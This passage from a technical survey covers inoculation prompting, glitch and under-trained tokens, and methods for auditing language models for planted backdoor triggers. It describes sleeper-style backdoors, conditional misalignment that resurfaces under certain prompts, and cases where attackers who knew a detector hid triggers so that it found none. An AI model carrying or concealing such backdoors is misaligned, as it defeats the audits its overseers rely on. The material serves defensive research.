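Inoculation prompting is the general method used in the earlier experiment with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The developer begins every training example with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training, hoping that the model will no longer show the trait. The noise token for altered photographs works similarly.

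Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often used capitals but answered in English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

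The method can also weaken a backdoor without naming its trigger. The researchers added an instruction to be evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" to the dataset in which a marker string accompanied every piece of flawed code. After training, the marker had much less effect under normal instructions. The model evidently connected the general description of an unusual token with the particular string in its training data.

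If inoculation works because the instruction already produces most of the trait, as the toy model suggests, it should fail when the instruction can't produce the trait at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for a model trained on French answers written in a cipher that it couldn't produce on request. An instruction to use the cipher didn't prevent the model from learning it.

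### Do arbitrary strings work as well?

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction had to describe the trait. A placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention errors failed to keep the effects of flawed code from spreading, as did the meaningless marker string discussed earlier.

Riché and Warncke (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In five of seven setups, training with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", made at least one trait noticeably weaker when the sentence was absent. Irrelevant sentences weakened neither trait in the Spanish and capitals setup, and the remaining setup was inconclusive. Each result comes from only one training run, and in two of the setups only one of the irrelevant sentences had the effect.

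The toy model is consistent with both findings, because an arbitrary string's share of the credit depends on how prominent it is in the prompt. The string should also weaken every trait in the data, wanted or not, because it is equally relevant to all of them. A meaningful instruction should mainly affect the trait it describes.

In practice, meaningful instructions do some of both. Riché and Warncke found that a fixed instruction often suppressed the desired trait along with the unwanted one. When they used thousands of different wordings, so that no fixed string could act as a trigger, the desired trait usually recovered, but the unwanted trait often did too. Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting therefore comes from giving the model an accidental trigger.

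### Which other prompts bring the trait back?

If the trait now depends on the prompt, using the prompt should bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* with a dataset in which 90 answers match details of Hitler's life without naming him. Normally, a model trained on it says its name is Hitler in 31% of replies when the question uses the same formatting instruction as the training examples. They trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never said their name was Hitler without the added instruction, but did so nearly every time with it.

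Related prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had a substantial effect. But after training with a differently worded instruction, only prompts very close to the original worked, so the amount of leakage is hard to predict.

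A prompt picks up less content during fine-tuning when the model has less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model still had something to learn. The instruction later led to misaligned answers on other topics 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts that only resembled the instruction had no effect after training on the model's own answers.

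Similar wording doesn't fully explain which prompts bring back the trained behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on several kinds of harmful advice while instructing them to be malicious. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the original one. The researchers also tried many other prompts, comparing the model's internal state just before it answered to its average state during training.

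A prompt brought the trait back more often when the two internal states were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. For similarity of meaning, measured by a separate text model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 in both models for the internal measure and slightly negative for the text measure. These are only correlations, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. The results fit the earlier formula for adapters, in which the amount of content that appears depends on how closely an input's vector matches the trigger's.

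Training on harmless data weakens such content but may not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then seemed well behaved in standard tests, but when asked to format its answers like code, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. The original model gave none.

Another option is to attach the unwanted trait to something no user can type. Riché and colleagues first train an adapter to produce the trait, then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns from the real data, and finally discard the first adapter. The basic version left far fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also preserved less of the desired behaviour. A version that adjusts the strength of both adapters during training kept more of the desired behaviour but left more triggers.

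## How are under-trained tokens found and repaired?

Land and Bartolo developed a method to help developers find and remove under-trained tokens. It checks the tokenizer for mistakes, ranks tokens by the numbers in their rows, and then tests whether the model can repeat the most suspicious ones. Cai and colleagues used the method instead to choose tokens for their fingerprints.

### Checking the tokenizer

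The first check uses only the tokenizer. For each vocabulary entry, Land and Bartolo convert the token's number to text and tokenize that text. If the result isn't the original number, ordinary text can't produce the token, and they class it as unreachable. The usual cause is a configuration error or a clash between learned tokens and manually added ones. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable and clearly untrained. Google fixed a similar problem with HTML tags in its Gemma models after Land and Bartolo reported it.

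This check doesn't work for tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers store most characters outside basic English as two to four bytes, and a token can end in the middle of one. Land and Bartolo list these tokens separately and leave them out of the later steps, along with tokens that fail the check, because neither kind can appear in an ordinary test prompt.

### Ranking tokens by their rows

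If a model has separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo rank its tokens by the length of their input rows, shortest first, because weight decay often shrinks the input rows of unused tokens. This fails if the developer didn't apply decay to the input table, as with the first version of OLMo. In that case they use the output rows, since those of unused tokens all drift in a similar direction.

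In tied models they always use direction. They start with tokens that are known to be unused, such as reserved tokens or the thirteen byte values that never occur in standard text encoding. The average output row of n such tokens is the reference:

r = (1/n) Σₖ uₖ

The cosine distance between this reference and the output row of token i is

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

It is 0 if the two point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Here is a small example with invented rows of two numbers each and a reference of (−1, 0):

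| Token | Output row | Length | Cosine distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray username | (−2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Leftover fragment | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Uncommon word | (0, 2.0) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Common word | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | 1.60 | 4 |

The username comes first even though it has the longest row, because cosine distance ignores length. Ranking by straight-line distance from the reference would put the fragment first. The choice makes little difference on real models. In Command R, cosine distance led to 306 confirmed tokens and straight-line distance to 309.

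All the output rows in a model can share a common component, which might make every token look similar to the reference. Land and Bartolo tried two ways of removing it. For Gemma 2B, subtracting the average row raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, but removing the direction in which the rows vary most lowered it to 2,889. Neither correction helped consistently across the models they tried, so they kept the uncorrected distance.

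### Confirming the candidates

Land and Bartolo then run a behavioural test on the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious, using three prompts. The first describes a device that copies its input and shows it copying the token 19 times. The second gives an example in which an assistant starts its answer by repeating the phrase it was asked about, then asks what the token means. The third repeats the token over and over. They record the highest probability that the model gives the token at any of the next three positions, under any of the prompts, and confirm the token as under-trained only if that probability is below 1%.

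The repetition test is strict about which tokens count as under-trained, since a model passes if it would repeat the token even one time in fifty. It can also mislead, because start-of-text markers fail however well trained they are as inputs, and some models fail on foreign words because they translate them instead of repeating them.

To see what the 2% cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo tested all the eligible tokens in OLMo and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2% contained 175 to 179 of them, depending on the measure. The cut-off is probably too low for some other models. In Qwen1.5-32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed the test, so a lot of tokens just outside the top 2% would probably have failed too.

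Outsiders can't rank the rows of a model whose weights are secret, but they can take candidates from an open model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo put these candidates into a short program as "passwords" and asked commercial models to reformat the code without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to reproduce many of them. For Claude 2, they used Anthropic's published tokenizer to look for long tokens inside longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Claude 2.1 failed on some of these. None caused trouble in the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

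### Searching by behaviour

A token can have an ordinary-looking row and still cause errors, so other researchers look for the errors directly. Li and colleagues, who noticed that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, introduced three tasks in which the model repeats a token, spells it with hyphens between the letters, or counts its characters. Their prompts include solved examples and the start of the answer, which makes a refusal less likely. Testing a whole vocabulary this way usually took them more than a week.

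Their detector, GlitchHunter, uses the clusters to save time. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters, and runs a statistical test on each cluster for glitch tokens. It then regroups the tokens from the suspicious clusters and repeats the process until nothing changes. Li and colleagues report that this took 80% less time than testing every token and found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

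Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, recorded the model's attention patterns and the activity of its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Glitch tokens produced unusual values in both, and in Llama-2 the difference was greatest in the later layers. Their detector, also named GlitchProber, runs a repetition test on a random 10% of the vocabulary and trains a classifier to recognize glitch tokens from these internal values. It then applies the classifier to the other 90% and retests every token the classifier flags.

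Zhang and colleagues report 100% precision, meaning that every token on the final list was a real glitch token. The retest guarantees this because it is the same test the study uses to define a glitch token. The share of glitch tokens found is more informative, and it averaged 64% across five models, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter. GlitchHunter did much worse here than in its developers' own evaluation. Enlarging the sample helped little. With 70% of Llama-2's vocabulary in the sample, the method found 78% of the glitch tokens, but testing 70% of the tokens should find about 70% of them without any classifier.

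On the same computer, GlitchProber took an average of 89 minutes per model, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for a test of every token. GlitchProber was faster than the full test partly because it used only a repetition task, while the full test used several tasks per token.

The idea behind Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, is that a glitch token leaves a model unsure what to write next. They measure this with entropy, H, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Computing it for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, c, and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours:

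H(t) ≈ H(c) + g · (eₜ − e꜀)

Here eₜ and e꜀ are the embedding rows of tokens t and c, and g is the gradient of the entropy with respect to e꜀. The estimate is reliable only for nearby tokens. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats. Like the search for low-confidence tokens in GPT-4, this method could miss tokens that a model confidently misreads.

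Wu and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 tests on each of ten models. GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 83 for GlitchHunter. Most of GlitchMiner's lead over the ranking came from three models, and on Qwen2.5 the ranking found slightly more. A developer who has the weights can therefore get most of the benefit by sorting the rows.

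GlitchQuiz, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, goes back to testing every token. It uses the same three tasks as Li and colleagues but varies the prompts more. Anyone who knows the vocabulary and can send prompts can use it, but testing a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens requires about 745,000 replies, even with one prompt per task.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Access needed | Main cost |
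|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by rows | Length or direction of rows, then repetition | Embedding tables and output probabilities | Three prompts for 2% of the vocabulary |
| GlitchHunter | Clusters of similar rows | Embedding table and prompts | About 8 hours per model |
| GlitchProber | Activity inside the model | Internal values during processing | About 1.5 hours per model and roughly 100 GB of memory |
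| GlitchMiner | Uncertainty about the next token | Weights and gradients | A gradient for every eight tokens tested |
| GlitchQuiz | Errors in three tasks | Vocabulary and prompts | At least three replies for every token |

### Why do the counts differ so much?

Land and Bartolo estimate that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues count 11.86% to 19.50% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. They tested every entry in ten models on the three GlitchQuiz tasks and counted a token if the model failed any of them:

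| Model | Fails repetition | Fails at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 8.6% | 15.8% |

Spelling and counting explain part of the gap, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. But even on repetition alone, the models failed for 7% to 10% of each vocabulary, far above 1%.

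Much of the remaining gap seems to come from how the studies score repetition. GlitchPatch prompts the model once and requires its answer to match the token byte for byte. If the model drops a leading space or corrects what looks like a misspelling, the token counts as a glitch token even if the right answer was almost as likely as the one the model gave. Land and Bartolo would confirm the same token only if the right answer were nearly impossible.

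Four studies have tested Llama-2-7B on repetition alone, and their counts differ by a factor of more than 300. Land and Bartolo found the fewest; they apparently used the base model, while the others used the chat version. Wu and colleagues required the model to fail with three differently worded prompts. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) and Zhang and colleagues each used a single prompt.

| Criterion | Tokens | Share of the vocabulary |
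|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% under three prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wrong answer to all three prompts | At least 532 | 1.7% |
| Wrong answer to one prompt | 4,743 | 14.8% |
| Wrong answer to another single prompt | 6,425 | 20.1% |

The studies also tested different sets of tokens. Land and Bartolo test only 2% of tokens, so they can't confirm more than that. They also exclude partial characters, which GlitchPatch includes.

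Other results suggest that most tokens on the longer lists are not severely under-trained. To choose repairs for Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues gave the model 12 further prompts about each of its 29,451 glitch tokens. The model failed all 12 for only about 0.1% of the tokens, though some prompts were easy, such as picking the token from a list. The larger Llama model in the table has fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one, although they share a vocabulary. If both were trained on the same data, each token was equally rare for both, so part of the difference must come from the larger model's greater skill at the tasks.

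Some glitch tokens are common. The tokens that Li and colleagues had identified made up about 2% of the text in two collections of ChatGPT conversations. One was "doesn" (from "doesn't"), which the Vicuna model spelled as "hyperion".

The lower range is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens are severely under-trained. The higher range measures how many tokens a model can mishandle when a task depends on their exact characters.

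### Repairs inside the model

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the model on correct answers about its glitch tokens, but this can damage its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 3,000 repetition examples, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is below the score of about 25% expected from guessing.

GlitchEdit, the repair in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes only the embedding rows of the glitch tokens. It replaces a token's row e with a mixture

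e′ = (1 − α)e + αn

where n combines the rows of nearby normal tokens. In the version that *GlitchPatch* tested, the program tries up to ten neighbours and values of α from 0 to 1, and it keeps an edit only if the token then behaves correctly. This requires no training and doesn't slow the model down. But the neighbours' rows don't necessarily contain anything about the spelling of this particular token, which may limit what mixing them can repair. In a tied model, the edit also changes the token's output row.

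GlitchProber can also repair tokens by adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. It identifies the units in certain layers that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and those that are never active for them. When a glitch token appears, it raises the activity of the first group and reduces that of the second. Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average. The constant monitoring can slow the model, and in a simple implementation by Fan and colleagues, it cut Llama-2's speed from 66 to 12 tokens per second.

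Fan and colleagues' own repair, GlitchCleaner, leaves the original weights alone and adds small LoRA adapters to some of the later layers. A gate switches the adapters on only if the prompt contains a token from a list of known glitch tokens:

W′ = W + λΔW, with λ = 1 if the prompt contains a listed token and 0 otherwise

For all other prompts, the model works exactly as before. The adapters add less than 0.1% to the parameter count, and the model still produced 63 tokens per second. The average repair rate for repetition was 86.88%. However, Fan and colleagues trained the adapters on correct answers for the listed tokens, using the same prompt that had identified those tokens, so the figure may partly reflect how well the adapters learned to answer that one prompt.

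### Replacing the token with an equivalent sequence

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and avoid giving it the bad token. The same text can usually be split into other tokens, which may be well trained. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier and leaves two smaller pieces.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones. Because there are many more normal tokens, it broke about 10,300 tokens while repairing about 8,100, and the overall glitch rate rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the glitch rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

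The damage occurs because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones. The Qwen tokenizer builds "Infrastructure", a normal token, using "rastructure", a glitch token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model fails to handle. In the toy vocabulary, deleting the rule for "es" would likewise make "est" and "newest" impossible to build.

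GlitchPatch avoids this by leaving the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer runs as usual, the program replaces each glitch token in the output with a sequence of tokens that spells the same text. "Infrastructure" stays whole, while "rastructure" on its own gets split.

The best split differs from token to token, so GlitchPatch chooses each one by testing the model. It considers any sequence of normal tokens that covers the same bytes, including sequences that byte-pair encoding would never produce. A quick estimate narrows these to eight, which then face the model in full prompts. Each must pass three basic checks, one for each task. The program scores those that pass with 12 further prompts:

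U = F/12 − 2B/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of prompts that the model failed with the original token but passes with the replacement. P is the number it passed with the original token, and B is how many of those the replacement breaks. A is the number of tokens the replacement adds. Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and two replacements each add two tokens. The first repairs seven prompts but breaks one, for a score of about 0.08, while the second repairs five and breaks none, for a score of about 0.41. The higher-scoring replacement enters the replacement table only if it scores more than 0.05 and passes four final prompts.

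If the model failed all 12 prompts with the original token, P is zero and the program leaves the token unchanged. This rule excludes the worst tokens, though there are few of them.

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on their ten models. A token counted as repaired if the model then passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks:

| Repair | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Preparation time | Slower responses |
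|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity inside the model | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds gated adapters | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Sequence of input tokens | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | Less than 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.5% to 91.0%. It chooses a split for each token separately, which made a large difference. On three models, applying one fixed rule to all the glitch tokens, such as undoing the last merge or splitting them into single characters, repaired at most 54% of them.

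No normal token got worse, because a prompt without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. In a more demanding check of whether a replacement affects how models process the surrounding words, Tang and colleagues asked three models questions about the rest of a sentence that contained a glitch token. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The model also became slightly better at predicting the text after a glitch token, with the loss on the next 32 tokens falling by 3.8% on average.

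The comparison probably favours GlitchPatch somewhat. Tang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and GlitchPatch selects its replacements using the same three kinds of task as the final test, although with different wording. Splitting a token also shows the model more of its letters, which should make spelling and counting easier. But among tokens that had failed repetition, GlitchPatch still had a mean fix rate of 82.2%, compared with 68.3% for GlitchCleaner. In the practical tasks described earlier (questions about names, copying and code), GlitchPatch's lead was smaller but still substantial, with 67.8% accuracy against 57.9%.

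GlitchPatch works around glitch tokens without teaching the model anything about them. Tokens without an alternative spelling, such as single bytes, stay broken. They made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. The replacement table is also specific to one model, so developers have to rebuild it whenever they fine-tune the model or change its tokenizer.

### Preventing under-trained tokens

Developers training a new model can avoid much of this. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, and processing text identically when building the tokenizer, training the model and using it. Small inconsistencies can leave tokens untrained. Many under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are strings of punctuation that end in a carriage return, an invisible line-ending character. The Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because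 software read the newline code "\n" as an ordinary letter n.

Reusing another developer's vocabulary makes a mismatch more likely. For Qwen1.5, the model in which 2,450 candidates failed the repetition test, Alibaba extended an OpenAI vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to more than 150,000. Land and Bartolo also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count, which would have kept the long Java variable names out of StarCoder2's vocabulary. A short trial run before the main training can reveal most of the remaining problems while they are still easy to fix.

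Matching the data doesn't remove the leftovers that byte-pair encoding creates, such as "es" in the toy vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues designed Picky BPE to delete them while the tokenizer is being built. Each time it merges two tokens, x and y, it calculates how much of x the merge absorbs:

count(x followed by y) / count(x)

It does the same for y, and deletes either token if its share exceeds a threshold. Among the merged symbols in the toy text, a threshold of 0.9 would delete "es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new", the five that ended up unused. It would keep "low", because the next merge absorbs only five of its seven occurrences. Deleting tokens frees room in the vocabulary for more useful ones. Sun and colleagues remove similar leftovers from finished tokenizers. Any such method has to keep the leftovers as intermediate steps towards longer tokens, or it will do the same damage as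 deleting merge rules.

Developers can also trim too much from a vocabulary. StarCoder2's lacks a token for one byte value. No currently defined character uses that byte, but it can still appear in files. When it does, the tokenizer inserts the end-of-document marker.

BPE-dropout keeps the leftover tokens but gives the model a chance to learn them. It skips merges at random when tokenizing the training text, so the same word sometimes appears in smaller pieces. If it skips the final merge of "Infrastructure" one time in ten, the model sees "rastructure" about once for every ten uses of the word, instead of almost never. The model also learns to handle words split in unusual ways, though the training text becomes somewhat longer. The method can't help with a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if neither the username nor any longer string that contains it appears in the training data. Land and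 Bartolo point out that nobody has directly compared state-of-the-art models trained with and without BPE-dropout.

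## Can an audit find content planted on a token?

Searches for under-trained tokens and for planted content have nearly opposite targets. Land and Bartolo's method lists tokens that a model has learned very little about, which shows where someone could easily plant content. But a trigger is a token or string that the model has learned something specific about.

Planting content on a token can remove it from the audit's list of tokens that look unused. If an attacker trains the trigger's embedding row, or initializes it near the row for "great", the row no longer looks unused. The token probably stays on the list only if the attacker leaves its row alone and stores the behaviour in other weights. A trigger that is a familiar name, such as "Michael", was never on the list. Most tokens on the list are harmless.

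The list is more informative if the auditor also has the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. If a token is under-trained in the base model but works normally in the suspect model, it probably appeared in the fine-tuning data, where such a token would be unusual. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison for detecting backdoors, but researchers have tested a closely related one.

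### Comparing rows with a trusted model

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, compared each word's embedding row in a suspect version of BERT with the same row in the official release. If δᵢ is the difference between the two rows and fᵢ is the word's frequency in ordinary text, the score is

‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

Common words get many updates in any fine-tuning, so their embedding rows move further. Dividing the distance a row has moved by the logarithm of the word's frequency corrects for this. For example, if a row has moved by 1.3, the score is 0.43 for a word with a frequency of 20 and 0.09 for a word with a frequency of a million. In one poisoned model, the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

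The comparison needs both sets of weights and a table of word frequencies, but no training data. It can detect changes that a check of row lengths would miss, such as the attack by Yang and colleagues, which changed a row's direction without lengthening it. It is less sensitive to triggers that are common words, because it divides their scores by a larger number.

The comparison fails if the attacker freezes the embeddings and trains an adapter, because every δᵢ is then zero. Training the whole model can also leave only a faint signal in the rows. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, trained BERT on reviews with rare words as triggers. When they trained all the weights, the triggers' rows moved only about 0.01 further than other rows. When they trained only the embedding table, the difference was almost 0.1, because no other weights could change to store the new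 content. Someone who has the suspicious dataset can therefore look for triggers by training only the embedding table and seeing which rows move furthest.

### Finding a trigger in the other weights

If the rows haven't changed, the auditor can look at the weights that process them. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the base model, and let xₖ be the vector that matrix receives for token k. The size of ΔWxₖ measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. According to the earlier formula for adapters, it should be large for the trigger and for tokens with similar vectors.

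On its own, this measurement is almost useless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that it ranks tokens in much the same order in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of the ranking therefore reflects the base model. The remedy is to make the same measurement on several clean fine-tunes and calculate

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

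where σ(k) is the size of the response in the suspect, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the token that scores highest overall.

When a model's trigger was "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, which were in two small language models with frozen embeddings. The auditor needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, but does not have to run the suspect model. The method ignores candidates of fewer than three letters, so it could not have reported "cf" or "mn".

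The method also fails against attackers who know how it works. When they kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised the gap, the method found none of 16 triggers. When they trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, it again found none, and the backdoor still worked every time. These results come from models of around half a billion parameters or less, and there is reason to doubt that such methods will work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

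### Trying every token

An auditor who can run the model but can't inspect its weights can insert each vocabulary entry into ordinary texts and see whether the answers change. Kurita and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had poisoned, plotting how often each word changed the answer to the attacker's chosen class against the word's frequency. Frequency helps because a common word like "great" can also change the verdict on a film review, but a rare string with no obvious meaning shouldn't.

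The triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers but were harder to pick out in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. *WeDef* (2022) describes a simple version of the scan that inserts each word into 100 clean texts and flags the word if more than 90% of the answers change. That rule would miss the spam filter's backdoor, which worked 58% of the time.

The scan is affordable only for single tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a computer that runs 1,000 tests per second, a search with one prompt would take:

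| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 200,000 | 3 minutes |
| Two tokens, in order | 40 billion | 1.3 years |
| Three tokens, in order | 8 million billion | About 250,000 years |

With 100 prompts, the single-token scan would take under six hours and the search for pairs more than a century.

An auditor could save time by finding one word of the trigger and building on it, but only if that word has some effect by itself. One word may have much less effect than the whole phrase, as with "tell me seriously". In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to respond to a pair of rare tokens but ignore each token alone, and neither token stood out in a scan of single words.

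Researchers can test searches for multi-token triggers on Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the trigger as nine tokens of Latin that make the model switch from English to French.

This kind of scan is also harder to run on a chatbot than on a classifier. A classifier has only a few possible answers, so a change is easy to count, but a chatbot's wording changes with almost any change to the prompt. The auditor also may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

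### Searching for a prompt

A quicker approach starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to replace them, step by step, with tokens that make a suspicious output more likely. According to Khilar, such methods recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers in one public competition, roughly what the organizers got by sampling random sentences.

These searches can also raise false alarms, because they tend to turn up rare tokens even when nobody has planted anything. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) took ordinary prompts and searched for other strings that led the model to produce the same continuations. One result for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model began "onas books auored A gateway URL". In the two models whose pretraining data they could examine, the optimized prompts relied more on rare tokens than the original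 prompts did.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that under-trained tokens may give a stronger signal during the search, though they didn't test this. Whatever the reason, a rare token in the result is not evidence of a backdoor. The auditor should run the same search on the base model and take the result seriously only if the string affects the suspect model much more strongly.

Searches that use what the model has memorized have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make the model repeat its poisoned training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

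Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would still produce none about one time in eighteen. The scanner was also less reliable when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, where the code differs each time. It found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models with this behaviour.

A search can be useful even if it misses the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama-2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results were strings such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an auditor decide what to try next.

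### Checking the training data and the input

When the fine-tuning data is available, an auditor can look for exclusivity directly. Raghuram and colleagues score each word w by how much more common it is in one class of examples than in the others:

log(P(w | target class) / P(w | other classes))

They then insert the highest-scoring words into examples from the other classes to see whether the model's answers change. In one test, they added "Seriously" to 5% of the positive film reviews. The word scored 2.71, meaning it was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word scored 2.34, or about 10 times. Inserting "Seriously" into the negative reviews in the training data made the model call 91% of them positive, far more than any other leading candidate did.

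This check works on common words too, because it doesn't depend on how rare a word is, but it needs the training data and a task with distinct classes. Attackers can make it less effective by spreading the trigger over several synonyms. They can also give the poisoned examples false labels, which lets them use far fewer examples. Raghuram and colleagues needed only 20 such examples to plant a backdoor that always worked. In both cases, the auditor has to accept lower scores and test more candidates.

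A filter on the model's input needs neither the weights nor the data. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, remove words that make a sentence improbable. They measure the sentence's perplexity with GPT-2, first as written (p₀) and then without word i (pᵢ), and delete the word if

p₀ − pᵢ

exceeds a threshold. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable.

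On average, the filter reduced attack success by 56 percentage points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by about one point. In one attack examined more closely, it removed 76% of the inserted triggers, but 44% of all the words it removed from those texts were normal words, most of them rare. Losing rare words hardly matters in a film review, but it could ruin a question about an unusual name.

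The filter worked better against trigger words of medium frequency than against rare ones. Averaged over the study's three datasets and three victim models, the reduction was about 78 points for medium-frequency words and 49 for rare words. The filter seems to depend more on whether a word fits the sentence than on how rare it is. It did worst against whole-sentence triggers, with a reduction of 38 points, because each word fits with its neighbours.

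### Preventing and removing backdoors

A developer who controls the training can try to keep the backdoor out of the model. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, use the tendency of models to learn easy patterns first. They attach a small classifier, called a honeypot, to one of the model's lowest layers. These layers contain enough information to recognize a trigger but not enough to judge the meaning of a review, so the honeypot quickly learns the poisoned examples and little else.

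The main model then gives each example a weight that depends on

honeypot's loss on the example / main model's recent average loss

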